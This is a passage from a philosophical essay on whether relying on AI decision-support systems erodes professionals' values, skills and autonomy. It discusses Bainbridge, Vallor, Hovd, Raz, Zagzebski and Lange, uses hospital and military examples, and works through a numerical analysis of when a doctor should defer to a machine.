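A professional can also keep all her options but stop caring about the same things, unlike the commander, who kept his values but lost an option. A hypothetical nurse works in an emergency department where software ranks waiting patients by their risk of dying. She used to consider pain as well, and would move a man with a kidney stone up the list. After a year of working from the software's ranking, she sees him as a minor case. Nobody argued her out of her concern for pain, and she can't remember giving it up.

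People's values change throughout their lives, and philosophers disagree about which changes are authentic. Buijsman and colleagues propose that, at a minimum, the person must in principle be able to become aware of the change, because otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits her central commitments. They fear that decision support produces changes that fail this condition, and that these changes accumulate.

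The condition may be too weak to support the fear. The nurse meets it even though she has noticed nothing, because she would become aware of the change if a colleague showed her how she had ordered patients a year earlier. Explaining what is wrong in her case requires a stricter test, such as John Christman's, under which the new priority is not really hers if she would be dismayed at how she came to have it.

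Buijsman and colleagues draw on two experiments. In one, by Vicente and Matute, people classified medical images, and some of them had help from a biased AI system. Those who had its help made more errors of the kind it made, and they kept making more errors than the others in a second task without it. In the other, by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, with a writing assistant that favoured one side. Their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards tended to reflect its bias. Only 10 percent detected the bias when it agreed with their existing view, and 30 percent when it did not.

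Neither result shows that a professional's values changed. Misclassifying an image is an error of fact. An opinion about social media is closer to a value, but the participants had not built a career on it. The image experiment also included only one unaided task, so it cannot show how long the effect lasts. Buijsman and colleagues predict that it will persist because, as Kidd and Birhane argue, people are most open to new beliefs when they are uncertain and curious, and those beliefs are hard to change later. This prediction is plausible because professionals often consult a decision-support system when they are uncertain.

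Filtering a person's options may also change their values. The philosopher Jon Elster described a fox that wants some grapes, cannot reach them and decides that it does not want them. He called this *adaptive preference formation* and considered it non-autonomous, though some philosophers disagree. A commander who sees only fast plans for years may similarly come to regard slower and safer ones as unrealistic, and then stop wanting them. He is in one way worse off than the fox, which knew about the grapes. Adomavicius and colleagues found experimental evidence of a much milder effect, in which an algorithm's recommendations significantly influenced how people rated videos.

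Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, expect a change of this kind in armed forces. They think commanders may increasingly judge operations by efficiency and precision, because data systems record these more easily than what people on the ground experience. Commanders would then learn the results of an operation through the same systems, so they would have few chances to discover what the measurements had left out, and the change could go unnoticed. Annett and Giordano offer no study of commanders to support this.

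Buijsman and colleagues consider changed values harder to repair than lost competence, which sometimes returns once the system is gone. A person whose values have changed uses the new ones to judge whether anything is wrong. If the nurse no longer cares much about pain, she will see little reason to recover her old concern for it. But a change that begins with a machine need not be a loss. If the software had instead shown her that she tended to overlook pain in patients who did not complain, and this had led her to care more about them, she could explain the change and would be glad of it.

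### Whether human advice does the same

Staff, textbooks and colleagues also shape decisions before anyone makes them. The human planners in the Air Force trial gave their commander three plans, and nobody supposes that this took away his autonomy. Textbooks teach doctors which symptoms to look for, and medical schools try to change what their students care about. Colleagues can be wrong without showing doubt. If such influence were enough to remove autonomy, nobody would ever have had any, so critics of decision support have to show that a machine's influence differs in a way that matters.

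Sometimes a filter takes a decision away from the user only because nobody asked him about it. According to a 2023 handbook from the US Center for Army Lessons Learned, a commander extremely short of time can direct his staff to develop just one course of action. A commander who does this knows he is giving up the alternatives. Likewise, if the commander with the blocked road had told the software to show the three fastest plans, the filter would have been his own decision, even if an unwise one.

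Opacity is a more general difference. A commander can ask a staff officer why he dropped a plan, whereas French and Lindsay point out that it is currently almost impossible to determine an AI system's reasons for a decision. But people cannot always report their own reasons. French and Lindsay cite a video game designed by the psychologist Joshua Correll, in which players had to decide quickly whether to shoot people who might be armed. Players were more likely to mistake an unarmed man for an armed one if he was Black, and Black and White players showed a similar bias. A staff officer with a bias like this could sincerely give a false account of why he preferred one plan to another. A filter can also mislead without being opaque. Ranking plans by speed is easy to understand, but the commander did not know that the software was doing it.

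It matters more whether the commander could have found out about the alternatives. A good staff officer who knows that his commander worries about civilians may suggest a slower plan without being asked. He can do so partly because he worked through the alternatives himself. An essay in the online journal War on the Rocks observes that older planning methods were laborious and forced planners to dwell on complex issues. When software produces ten plans in eight seconds, nobody in the room knows why the others were rejected.

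Software can also be easier to question than people. If it lets the commander sort the full list by civilian deaths, he can quickly find the fifth plan, while a junior officer may be too nervous to admit that he left it out. A chatbot can also answer questions about what it omitted, though its answer may not reveal why. French and Lindsay hope that AI could do some of the questioning itself. They cite Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people became more willing to resist a harmful authority after someone else had challenged it, and suggest that a system could ask soldiers whether they are sure about what they are doing. These differences depend on the system's design and the staff's habits, so they do not show that machines generally shape choices more harmfully than people do.

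The remaining difference is scale. One prejudiced colleague influences a ward, but a popular program can put patients in the same order in every hospital that buys it. Textbooks also reach a whole profession, but anyone can read them and publish objections. Defense One (2026), citing an Air Force Research Laboratory paper, reports that wide use of large language models can homogenise their users' thinking. Scale matters because it leaves a nurse with fewer people whose judgement could show her that hers has changed. If she suspects that she has stopped caring about pain, she might ask a friend at another hospital how she would order the same patients. If the friend has spent the year working from the same software, she may well agree, and her agreement will not show whether the nurse's judgement has changed. Scale does not by itself make any one nurse less autonomous, because the software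 influences her just as much whether ten other people use it or ten thousand.

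## Arguments that automation wears away skill and moral judgement

People who stop doing a task usually get worse at it. A person who relies on a machine may therefore lose the abilities needed to question its advice or manage without it. Psychologists who studied industrial control wrote about this problem in the early 1980s, and philosophers have since extended the argument from technical skill to moral judgement.

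### The operator who practises least

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) considered industrial plants where automatic controls run the process and a human operator stands by. Designers who think people are unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the controls and take over when they fail.

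An operator who only watches an automated process does not practise the skills she needs to take over. When an experienced operator moves a process to a new level, she makes few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, whereas a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Fine timing fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may control the plant like a novice. If the output swings, she will also have trouble telling a fault in the plant from her own mistake. And she usually takes over because something has gone wrong, when the job requires more skill than normal.

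Suppose an operator used to correct 300 disturbances a year by hand, 6 of them serious, and automatic controls now correct the 294 routine ones. She still has to handle the 6 serious ones, but she no longer does the routine work from which she learned how the plant responds.

An operator's knowledge of the plant fades too. People recall best what they use often, and Bainbridge held that such knowledge develops only through use and feedback. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A plant could run well for decades and become dangerous as those operators retired, even if none of them had forgotten anything.

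Bainbridge concluded that a person who monitors an automated system "has been given an impossible task". Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log does not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The operator also cannot check in real time that a computer is following its rules, since it works faster than she does and considers more factors. She can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why hers should decide what is acceptable.

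The doctor with a sepsis alert is better placed than the plant operator because she can open every patient's chart, and she keeps practising her skills if she does. If she only approves the alerts, she is in much the same position as the operator. Bainbridge thought that even an operator who follows a computer's advice step by step gets no practice in "being 'intelligent'", because she does not work out the steps herself.

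### Vallor's argument about moral skill

The philosopher Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, argues that soldiers could lose the ability to judge when and how to use force. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, illustrates this ability by retelling an incident from 2004. Villagers near the Afghan–Pakistani border spotted a sniper team that included Paul Scharre, a US Army Ranger. A girl of five or six then approached the team with some goats, acting as a spotter for Taliban fighters. She was technically a lawful target under the laws of war, but nobody on the team considered shooting her, and nobody mentioned the option when they later discussed what they might have done differently.

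Vallor starts from Aristotle's view that virtues come from practice. An honest person wants to tell the truth, but has also learned whom to tell, when, and how much. At first she follows the example of someone who is already honest, and after enough practice she can see for herself what a particular situation demands and act accordingly. Aristotle called this ability *phronesis*, or practical wisdom.

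Virtue depends on moral skill, since someone who means well without it will often get things wrong. It also takes more than skill, because a person can know the right thing to do and not do it, or do it only to be praised. If machines choose targets and decide how much force to use, soldiers will not make those decisions and so will not learn to make them well. Vallor concludes that practical wisdom in the use of force, and military virtues such as courage, honour and compassion, may then fail to develop.

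She thinks this would be a serious loss even if the machines decided better than people and killed fewer civilians. One reason is that she thinks moral skill is valuable in itself, as many people think handicraft is even though factories make good furniture. She also thinks that military virtue separates soldiers from criminals and mercenaries, gives enemies some reason for restraint, and lets a society welcome its soldiers home. These are reasons to regret the loss, but not evidence that soldiers would be less autonomous. A carpenter who can no longer cut a joint by hand has lost a valuable skill, but she may still direct her own life as well as before.

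Vallor treats deskilling as a possible danger. She says that whether a particular technology deskills people is an empirical question that depends on how they use it, and that computers have freed many office workers from filing and copying for more demanding work. Green is more confident in *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling*, and expects people who delegate decisions to AI to lose moral skill unless they make an effort to keep it.

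### Whether supervising a machine is enough practice

Vallor doubts that an army could preserve moral skill by having a person supervise the machine, partly because supervisors have so little time. Some weapon systems allow only a fraction of a second for a veto, and she expects that one person will supervise dozens or hundreds of robots. If 100 drones each propose one strike an hour, their supervisor has 36 seconds for each proposal.

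Her main objection would hold even with more time. She imagines software that defends government networks and asks a person to approve each counterattack. (She calls this person "on the loop", but the software cannot act without approval, so her argument also covers people in the loop.) The supervisor deserves the authority to override the software only if they have expertise in the same or similar decisions. People gain that expertise by making such decisions repeatedly and learning from the results and from experts' corrections, so new supervisors cannot gain it once software makes all the decisions.

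Vallor argues that soldiers have moral skill to lose even though they already make snap judgements under fire. She holds that moral expertise is what allows people to judge well without stopping to reason. A soldier who decides in a second draws on what she learned in earlier cases.

Her argument is less convincing on whether approving decisions can itself be practice. An editor can learn to judge novels without writing one by reading many manuscripts, forming an opinion of each and finding out how the published ones are received. Whether a supervisor can learn in a similar way depends largely on how the army organises her work. She could if she reached her own view before seeing the machine's and later heard what each strike had done, but she will learn very little if she has 36 seconds and never hears who was killed.

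Vallor considers several ways to preserve moral skill. She doubts that armies will give up automation, because it is so useful. They could try to develop moral skill in the engineers who program the machines, but engineers would have no way to practise it either, and reading about ethics is not enough. She also doubts that war games and simulators have the moral gravity to produce real virtue. She would prefer armies to automate only where human judgement is consistently and gravely inadequate, and to leave soldiers real decisions elsewhere.

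If machines made the wrong decision in 2 strikes out of 100 and soldiers in 4, leaving 500 strikes to soldiers under that policy would mean about 10 more mistakes, some of them fatal to civilians. Vallor accepts that casualties must count in any moral assessment, but does not say how many the practice would justify.

AI could also improve moral skill, which Vallor calls upskilling. It could point out morally important features of a battlefield, or give soldiers feedback on how well their habits fit norms of honour and restraint. For example, it might show an officer that she approves strikes near homes more readily at the end of a long shift. This avoids eroding her moral skill, because she still makes the decision and the machine helps her make it better. *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, a later paper by Vallor, argues that the only acceptable use of AI is to support people's moral and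 intellectual improvement. It warns that present economic and political conditions may favour replacing human expertise instead.

### Hovd's critique

Hovd objects that Vallor's argument works only if military virtue is unlike any other kind. In a 2015 paper that he quotes, Vallor wrote that soldiers can acquire the virtues of their profession only in war, not in a classroom or even a simulator. If military courage is just courage exercised in war, a decent person who becomes a soldier already has most of what they need. They have to learn to understand what is happening around them and pick up some new practical skills, but they don't have to relearn right and wrong.

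Hovd uses one of Vallor's own examples. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in My Lai and a neighbouring hamlet in Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, realised what was happening and landed between the advancing troops and fleeing villagers. Hovd points out that Thompson's family valued integrity and denounced the racism around them in Georgia, and that he had been a Boy Scout and active in his church. This upbringing plausibly prepared him for that day at least as much as his military experience did.

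But the wrong at My Lai was obvious, and the hard part was opposing his own side. Other military decisions are hard to judge. Suppose a strike on a rocket depot is likely to kill four civilians. A good upbringing teaches an officer to avoid killing civilians, but not whether four deaths are too many or how far to trust the estimate. She might learn that from handling many cases and from people who have handled more. Vallor can therefore give up the claim that military virtue is unique and still argue that soldiers without practice would recognise a massacre but judge badly in difficult cases. Hovd could reply that the officer lacks only practical skill, but deciding how many deaths destroying a depot would justify is a moral judgement, and an officer who has never had to make one may make it badly.

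Hovd also argues that if only people with experience of war can judge its conduct, the US Congress is no better able to oversee the military than an untrained supervisor is to oversee robots. This objection is weaker than it seems, because legislators can question experienced officers, as a hospital's board can question surgeons. Civilian control would still suffer if no experienced officers were left. Hovd also notes that the average modern soldier sees too little combat to form habits there. If so, automation would take little practice from most soldiers, although it could still matter for the few who regularly make targeting decisions.

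Hovd offers a different account of how technology could cause deskilling. In 1951, the National Basketball Association doubled the width of the lane, the area in front of the basket, to curb tall stars such as George Mikan. Mikan's abilities had not changed, but they gave him less of an advantage. Hovd thinks soldiers' moral skills similarly depend on the institution around them, including its roles, rules, customs and equipment. A soldier acts as part of a collective effort, so judging well includes understanding what that effort is doing. When new technology changes what an army can do, soldiers with the same character and training may no longer understand the effort well enough to judge well.

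Hovd is most concerned about how drones changed the scale of air strikes. They made air power cheaper and put no pilots at risk, so the US government could use it more often. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser under President Obama, argued that drones did not in themselves violate the laws of war, and that the United States had long used air strikes against enemy leaders. Hovd replies that looking at the technology by itself leaves out how much governments use it, and what it is like for civilians to live with armed aircraft constantly overhead. Operators might judge each strike carefully without anyone judging the campaign as a whole. He expects deskilling among military leaders more than among ordinary operators, because leaders are responsible for the whole campaign.

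This is a loose use of "deskilling", since the leaders have lost no ability and only face a harder task. The harder task still affects their autonomy, because a general who cannot grasp the combined effect of his orders cannot make them serve his values. But Hovd is mainly concerned with whether institutions work well. He considers it largely unproblematic if ethical knowledge moves from professionals into rules and equipment, provided the institution keeps it. An army could then behave very well even if few of its officers exercised any judgement.

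### What would separate the two views

Vallor and Hovd would expect different results from a comparison of two army units with similar recruits and training, where one has used targeting software for five years and the other has always chosen targets by hand. Officers from both units would do two exercises without the software.

| Exercise | If Vallor is right | If Hovd is right |
|---|---|---|
| Judge one proposed strike | Officers from the automated unit do worse, especially those who never chose targets by hand | The two units do about equally well |
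| Judge a campaign of a thousand strikes | Officers from the automated unit again do worse | Both units do badly if their rules and reports suit only small campaigns |

The remedies would also differ. Vallor's account implies that the officers need more practice, while Hovd's implies that better reports on the total harm to civilians could improve their decisions without retraining. Both accounts could be right, and an army might need both remedies.

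Such a study would be hard to carry out because researchers would need a measure of moral skill, and people disagree about the right answers in the cases that require the most skill. Neither Vallor nor Hovd presents measurements of soldiers' judgement. Some evidence, such as the research on auditors that Buijsman and colleagues cite, suggests that technical skill declines with automation. Moral judgement may not decline in the same way, partly because people also practise it at home and among friends, whereas they rarely audit companies outside work. The Australian National University's *TWCF Project Description* states that automating tasks in other fields diminishes people's skill at them, but treats the effect on moral skill as a question for research.

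### Practical wisdom in command

In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who both teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, apply the argument to commanders and their staffs. They start from Aristotle's remark that people become just by doing just acts, and infer that people also learn to defer by deferring. A commander who keeps accepting a machine's recommendations without reflection is forming a habit of deferring, even if the recommendations are excellent. They do not oppose AI, and they think a commander who routinely ignored useful tools would lack prudence.

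They offer no evidence that this erosion has happened, and base their case on Aristotle's account of habit instead. They describe the Israeli military's use of AI in Gaza to show how much it sped up targeting, but decline to judge whether the leaders involved lost any moral skill.

That account allows for some harmless deference. Commanders have always relied on staff officers, and Ringquist and Thompson themselves compare AI to a trusted one. If accepting good advice destroyed practical wisdom, commanders with capable staffs would have lost theirs. A commander can keep using his judgement by asking what a plan assumes and whom it would harm. He knows what to ask because he probably spent years drawing up such plans himself.

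His junior officers may not get those years. If software drafts the plans, a captain may reach high command without ever having to choose between a fast route and a safe one and defend the choice to a sceptical superior. The danger is therefore greater for people who have not yet acquired practical wisdom than for those who have, as with the later generations of plant operators. Ringquist and Thompson recommend that officers learn staff work both with and without AI, partly because commanders will sometimes have to plan without it.

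### When a lost skill is lost autonomy

Losing a skill does not always make a person less autonomous, as Buijsman and colleagues accept for mental arithmetic and, in some cases, for writing code. Someone who uses a calculator still decides what to add up and what to do with the total. She can also spot an absurd answer and borrow another calculator if hers breaks.

Buijsman and colleagues see more danger where people must keep monitoring a machine's decisions, or must also make decisions where the machine isn't available. This view, their concern about values, and the arguments of Bainbridge and Vallor together suggest that losing a skill reduces a person's autonomy when she needs that skill to check the system, to decide without it, or to set its goals.

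Checking a system often takes less skill than doing its work. A nurse who can no longer calculate a dose by hand may still know that ten times the usual amount is wrong. She would probably miss a dose that was 30 percent too high, so how much skill she needs depends on which errors the machine makes. She also needs confidence in her own judgement. Buijsman and colleagues warn of *metacognitive deskilling*, in which people come to doubt the judgements they make without AI. A doctor who can still read a chart but no longer trusts her reading will be poor at checking a system's alerts.

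People may need to make decisions without a system because it has broken down or because they have reasons to stop using it. If a hospital's nurses can no longer decide for themselves which patients should be seen first, they cannot easily abandon software that ranks patients by priorities they have come to reject. Calculators do not create this problem, because arithmetic does not depend on contested values.

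Moral skill matters most in setting ends, such as deciding whether reopening a road faster is worth the additional civilian deaths. Good values are not enough for this. Suppose an officer cares about civilians but, after years of approving plans, no longer notices that closing a road would cut a village off from its only clinic. His values have not changed, but his decisions no longer express them, which would not happen if he had only lost the ability to do arithmetic.

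The test depends partly on what a person's job requires. A family doctor who refers a patient to a surgeon is no less autonomous for being unable to operate, because nobody asks him to approve each incision. A hospital could likewise move responsibility for sepsis alerts from its doctors to a team that still knows how to assess them. The doctors would then have less authority, but everyone would know who was deciding. A doctor who must approve alerts she can no longer assess is worse off, because she is still answerable for a judgement she cannot make.

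## Arguments about when relying on a machine is justified

The case for relying on machines begins with examples in which deferring serves the person's own purposes. Suppose a driver with a poor sense of direction wants to reach a hospital before her father's operation. She should follow her phone's directions rather than guess. She chose where to go and why, and the phone helps her get there. If she insisted on finding the way herself, she would be more self-reliant but less likely to arrive in time, which is what she most wants.

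### Authority as a service

The best-known account of when to defer comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. He called his answer the *service conception* because it treats an authority as legitimate only if it serves the people it directs. According to his *normal justification thesis*, a person should accept an authority's directives if following them is likely to make her act better on the reasons that already apply to her than following her own judgement would. The driver easily passes this test. A doctor would fail it if she followed sepsis software that her hospital had tuned to save money on beds, however well it predicted costs, because saving money is not her reason for treating patients.

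Raz exempted matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than getting the answer right. A dating service might be better than a man at predicting whom he would be happy with, but he could still reasonably want to choose his own wife.

Raz also required that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticises his account over this requirement, which is demanding for people who use machines. Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, imagines someone deciding whether to adopt an animal she cannot see, using only the output of a program that tells dogs from wolves. The program has a high reported success rate, but every wolf in its training images stood in snow, so it learned to detect snow. Its success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well it will classify a wolf on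 grass.

Raz wrote mainly about authorities such as governments, whose directives give people reasons to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) contrasts this *practical authority* with *theoretical authority*, which gives people reasons to believe something, as a doctor's diagnosis does. Decision-support systems usually have only theoretical authority. Even an alert that recommends antibiotics does not oblige the doctor to prescribe them. In *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, Star and Delmas discuss Stephen Darwall's attack on Raz. Darwall thinks that practical authority has to be *second-personal*, which means roughly that it depends on the demands people can address to one another. On a view like his, a doctor might have excellent reason to believe an alert but would never be obliged to obey it.

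In 2012 Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's account of authority from action to belief. According to Baril's review of her book *Epistemic Authority*, an authority in this sense is anything a conscientious person would let stand in for her own attempt to find the truth, including thermometers and GPS systems. On her account, a person is justified in deferring if she conscientiously judges that a belief she takes from the authority is more likely to survive her later reflection than one she works out alone. Zagzebski's conclusion that deferring is compatible with autonomy is plausible, because the person uses her own judgement to choose the authority and to decide whether to keep it.

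Zagzebski's argument for trusting other people applies only partly to machines. She reasons that everyone has to trust their own faculties, and that consistency then requires some trust in others whose faculties are similar. A neural network does not work much like a human mind, so consistency gives a doctor no reason to trust the network. The doctor needs evidence that it is reliable, such as its record on patients like her own.

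Baril doubts that authority extends as far as Zagzebski thinks. She suggests that on moral and religious questions, understanding the reasons for one's beliefs, and forming those beliefs through that understanding, may be an important part of living well. Like Raz's exemption, this view would let a doctor rely on a machine to judge whether a patient has sepsis, but not whether a dying patient's last weeks are worth prolonging.

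### Delegating on one's own terms

A person who deliberately delegates to a machine can set the terms on which she relies on it. Suppose that before a run of night shifts, a doctor studies the sepsis software's results at her hospital. She finds that it outperforms her on adults with common infections, and decides to follow its alerts about them without checking each one. She assesses transplant patients herself because the software has handled few of them. Every month she reviews thirty charts to see how its recommendations turned out.

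On a procedural account of autonomy, she is still autonomous when she defers, because she formed her policy of deference by reasoning and would endorse it on reflection. She also meets the added requirement of substantive accounts, because in setting the terms on which she follows the software, she treats herself as entitled to decide.

The terms of the doctor's policy can limit which of her reasons the software displaces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a manager whose instructions override an employee's view that another method would be more efficient, but not the employee's objection that the task is dangerous or immoral. Similarly, the doctor's policy can replace her estimate of how likely sepsis is while leaving her free to respect a patient's refusal of antibiotics.

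Armed forces have long let commanders delegate tasks while keeping responsibility for them. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, notes that under US Navy regulations a captain is responsible for her ship even while she is asleep. If the crew negligently causes a collision, the Navy relieves her of command, because her job included building a crew that could act responsibly without her. Filler argues that a commander who authorises a system to engage certain targets within set limits has likewise delegated the execution and kept the responsibility. But he holds that a commander who cannot explain when and why a system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it.

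Keeping responsibility does not guarantee autonomy. A captain who leaves her ship to the crew out of laziness is still responsible for it. Delegation expresses a person's autonomy only while her reasons for it hold, or while she would notice if they stopped holding. If a vendor updates its sepsis software in March and a doctor keeps following it because of January's results, she is relying on evidence about a version she no longer uses.

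Filler cites the political theorist Toni Erskine for the view that commanders abdicate rather than delegate when they treat a system's outputs as authoritative and do not judge them. Taken strictly, this would count against the doctor on the night shift, who accepts each alert about a common infection without reassessing it. But she judged that class of alerts in advance, and she keeps checking that judgement. Filler accepts that commanders can exercise judgement when they set a system's limits, so he has little reason to deny that she does too.

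### Replacing one's own reasons

Raz and Zagzebski think deference to an authority generally works by *preemption*, meaning that a person lets the authority's verdict replace her own reasons instead of weighing it against them. For example, suppose a father feels his daughter's forehead and guesses that her temperature is 39 degrees, but a thermometer reads 37. He discards his guess and accepts the reading, rather than averaging the two and concluding that her temperature is 38.

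One argument for preemption is based on the system's track record. If the system is right more often than its user, she will probably replace a better answer with a worse one each time she overrides it. Another argument is that a user who adjusts a recommendation may count the same evidence twice. For example, if sepsis software has already used a patient's pulse to estimate the risk, a doctor who raises the estimate because the pulse is fast has double counted it.

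In Raz's version of preemption, a person has a reason not to *act* on the considerations that the authority has replaced, but is free to think about them. The father can still notice that his daughter looks flushed and wonder why.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange asks whether people should let AI systems preempt their own reasons. He grants that some systems may be genuine authorities, and that preemption looks especially attractive for systems that never tire and often outperform experts. But he thinks the standard objections to preemption apply more strongly to AI than to people.

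One of these objections is that no authority considers everything. A patient may tell his doctor about a recent trip that is not in his chart. The doctor would probably ask a human specialist whether he knew about the trip. Lange fears that a system's impressive record will tempt users to assume it has already considered their reasons.

Another objection, which Lange credits to Jennifer Lackey, is that preemption can keep people trusting a bad authority, since it requires them to set aside the reasons that might have changed their minds. A human authority may reveal his unreliability by contradicting himself or breaking the standards of his field. Lange thinks AI systems show fewer such signs, and some also select what their users see.

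Finally, a person who sets aside her own reasons to follow a machine may not learn the reasons for its recommendation. A doctor can often reconstruct a specialist's reasoning, but an opaque system may give her only an output, which leaves her with a belief that is probably true but no understanding of why it is true.

The objection about missing evidence is the strongest one against preemption, because the case for preemption rests entirely on accuracy. The objection about understanding is weaker. The father loses nothing by not knowing how the thermometer works, and a doctor who follows a system can still study the chart to learn from the case. The objection about bad authorities counts almost as much against weighing the evidence oneself, because a system that has chosen everything a person reads has probably shaped her own reasons too.

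Lange proposes a *total evidence view*, on which a system's output is one of the user's reasons, though often a weighty one. The user should withhold or reconsider her deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- Another authority of similar reliability disagrees with it.
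- She has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

In every other situation she defers, which makes the rule closer to preemption than its name suggests. Someone who weighed all the evidence would always give her own reading of a case some weight, even when none of the four conditions held. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a restricted kind of preemption, on which people may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. A doctor might work for months without noticing which of the two rules she was following.

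### When the person and the machine disagree

Arithmetic can show when a person should trust their own evidence over a machine's recommendation. Suppose a doctor and a machine each judge whether a patient has an infection, and the doctor is right 80 percent of the time and the machine 90 percent. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the machine is no more likely to be wrong about the patients she misjudges than about the rest.

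Suppose a machine answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 90 percent of cases and a doctor does so in 80 percent, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The machine alone is right in 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 of cases, and the doctor alone in 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. They therefore disagree in 0.26 of cases, and the machine is right in 0.18/0.26, or 69 percent, of those. If the doctor knows nothing else, she should follow the machine.

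Now suppose the doctor has unusually good evidence about one patient. He has just told her that he started taking a drug that can cause fever, and it isn't in his record. With evidence this good she is right 95 percent of the time, while the machine, which lacks it, is still right 90 percent of the time. The machine is right and the doctor wrong in 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 of such cases, and the reverse is true in 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. The machine is therefore right in only 0.045/0.14, or 32 percent, of their disagreements. If she deferred in those cases, she would be replacing her answer with one about half as likely to be right.

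Always deferring to the better performer is therefore a mistake in some cases that the user can identify. How much harm the rule does depends on how common those cases are. Suppose the doctor has evidence this good about 40 patients in 100, and is right about 38 of them. She is right about only 42 of the other 60, so her overall accuracy is still 80 percent.

| Policy | Right about the 40 patients | Right about the other 60 | Total |
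|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust herself | 38 | 42 | 80 |
| Always follow the machine | 36 | 54 | 90 |
| Trust herself on the 40 and the machine on the rest | 38 | 54 | 92 |

Most of the improvement comes from deferring, and her own judgement adds two correct answers. Even this gain requires her to know how reliable she is in each kind of case. Suppose her sense of having good evidence is worthless, so that she is right 80 percent of the time about both groups. If she overrules the machine whenever they disagree about the 40, she will be right about 32 of them instead of 36. Her total will be 86, lower than if she had always deferred. A defender of preemption could reasonably advise such a doctor, and anyone prone to algorithm aversion, to defer in every case.

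The example also assumes that the doctor's errors and the machine's are independent. In practice, a case that is easy for the doctor may also be easy for the machine. On a textbook scan, she might be right 95 percent of the time and the machine 98 percent. The machine would then be right in 72 percent of their disagreements, and her confidence would be no reason to overrule it. The case of the patient with the new drug was different because the doctor knew something that the machine did not. This is why Lange's condition about reasons that the system did not consider matters so much, and why feeling sure is not enough to meet it.

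People can also go wrong by deferring to a machine that agrees with them. Jäger argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) that preemption, or replacing one's own reasons with an authority's verdict, gives especially problematic results when the two agree. In the original example, the doctor and the machine are both right in 72 percent of cases and both wrong in 2 percent, so when they agree they are right 97 percent of the time. A doctor who replaced her own reasons with the machine's verdict would be only 90 percent sure. If she would give a dangerous treatment only when at least 95 percent sure, she would withhold it from patients who ought to have it.

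Agreement is much less reassuring if the errors overlap. If the machine were wrong only about patients whom the doctor also misjudged, they would agree in 90 percent of cases and be right in 89 percent of those. A doctor who learned to read scans from the machine might share its errors without knowing it.

The doctor has to examine the patient and read the chart to find out whether she knows something the machine does not, and this is much of the work she hoped to save. Lange sees a benefit in this, since it keeps her expertise in use, but he admits that his view is demanding in practice. He also expects few current systems to qualify as authorities. He thinks narrow medical-imaging systems come close if they have passed rigorous clinical validation and clinicians can question odd results.

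### Answering to the people affected

So far the doctor has only had to get the answer right. People who make grave decisions may also owe others a justification. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that such people have a duty to exercise human judgement, and that strong automation bias breaches it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who makes a decision with grave consequences for others must be able to justify it by reasons about the particular case.
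2. An operator who follows a machine despite contrary evidence relies instead on his belief that the machine is reliable.
3. That belief is a reason about the system, and says nothing about the person whose life is at stake.
4. "The system is usually right" is therefore not enough, by itself, to justify the decision.

If a doctor sends a man home and he later dies of lung cancer, his family will want to know what she made of the shadow on his scan. Saying only that the software has a good record does not answer their question.

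But reasons about a system are often reasons about the case too. If a doctor says "his blood test was positive, and the test is right 98 times in 100", she is citing a fact about an instrument, but nobody would say she had failed to justify her diagnosis. A positive result from a reliable test is evidence about this patient, and so is the output of a reliable AI system. The doctor who sent the man home, by contrast, saw evidence against the machine's answer and cannot explain why she set it aside. If she could say, "I saw the shadow, but the software has a strong record on shadows like his, and mine is worse," her answer would be about both the software and the patient, and the family might accept it. Babushkina holds that a responsible person who decides with AI must evaluate her reasons for acting, which include her reasons for believing the system.

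The argument is stronger for killing than for diagnosis, because the decision to kill depends less on facts. The laws of war require attacks to be *proportionate*, meaning that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Filler argues that proportionality is a qualitative judgement, not a calculation. For instance, an algorithm may estimate how much damage a strike would do to a shrine, but it cannot evaluate the spiritual or political injury.

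A good track record cannot settle questions of proportionality either. Sepsis software can be checked against laboratory results that eventually show who was infected, but no test shows whether twelve civilian deaths were too many for a bridge. Calling a system "usually right" about proportionality could mean only that it usually agrees with the people who trained or tested it. The track-record argument for preemption therefore does not apply, and an officer who defers to the system has no evidence that he would do worse deciding for himself.

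The duty to exercise judgement is separate from autonomy. A doctor who sets her own policy for relying on a machine during night shifts governs her decisions, but a patient's family could still complain that nobody thought about their father's case. Conversely, an officer might consider every strike carefully only because regulations force him to.

### The dignity argument

Jovchevski and colleagues base the duty partly on an argument about autonomous weapons that they credit to Christof Heyns and Robert Sparrow. Human life has an inherent worth that people must recognise even in war. An enemy soldier may lose his right not to be attacked, but he is still a person, not just an obstacle. A machine cannot recognise his worth or show concern for him. An army that lets a machine decide to kill him therefore fails to respect his dignity, even if the machine has correctly identified him as a lawful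 target.

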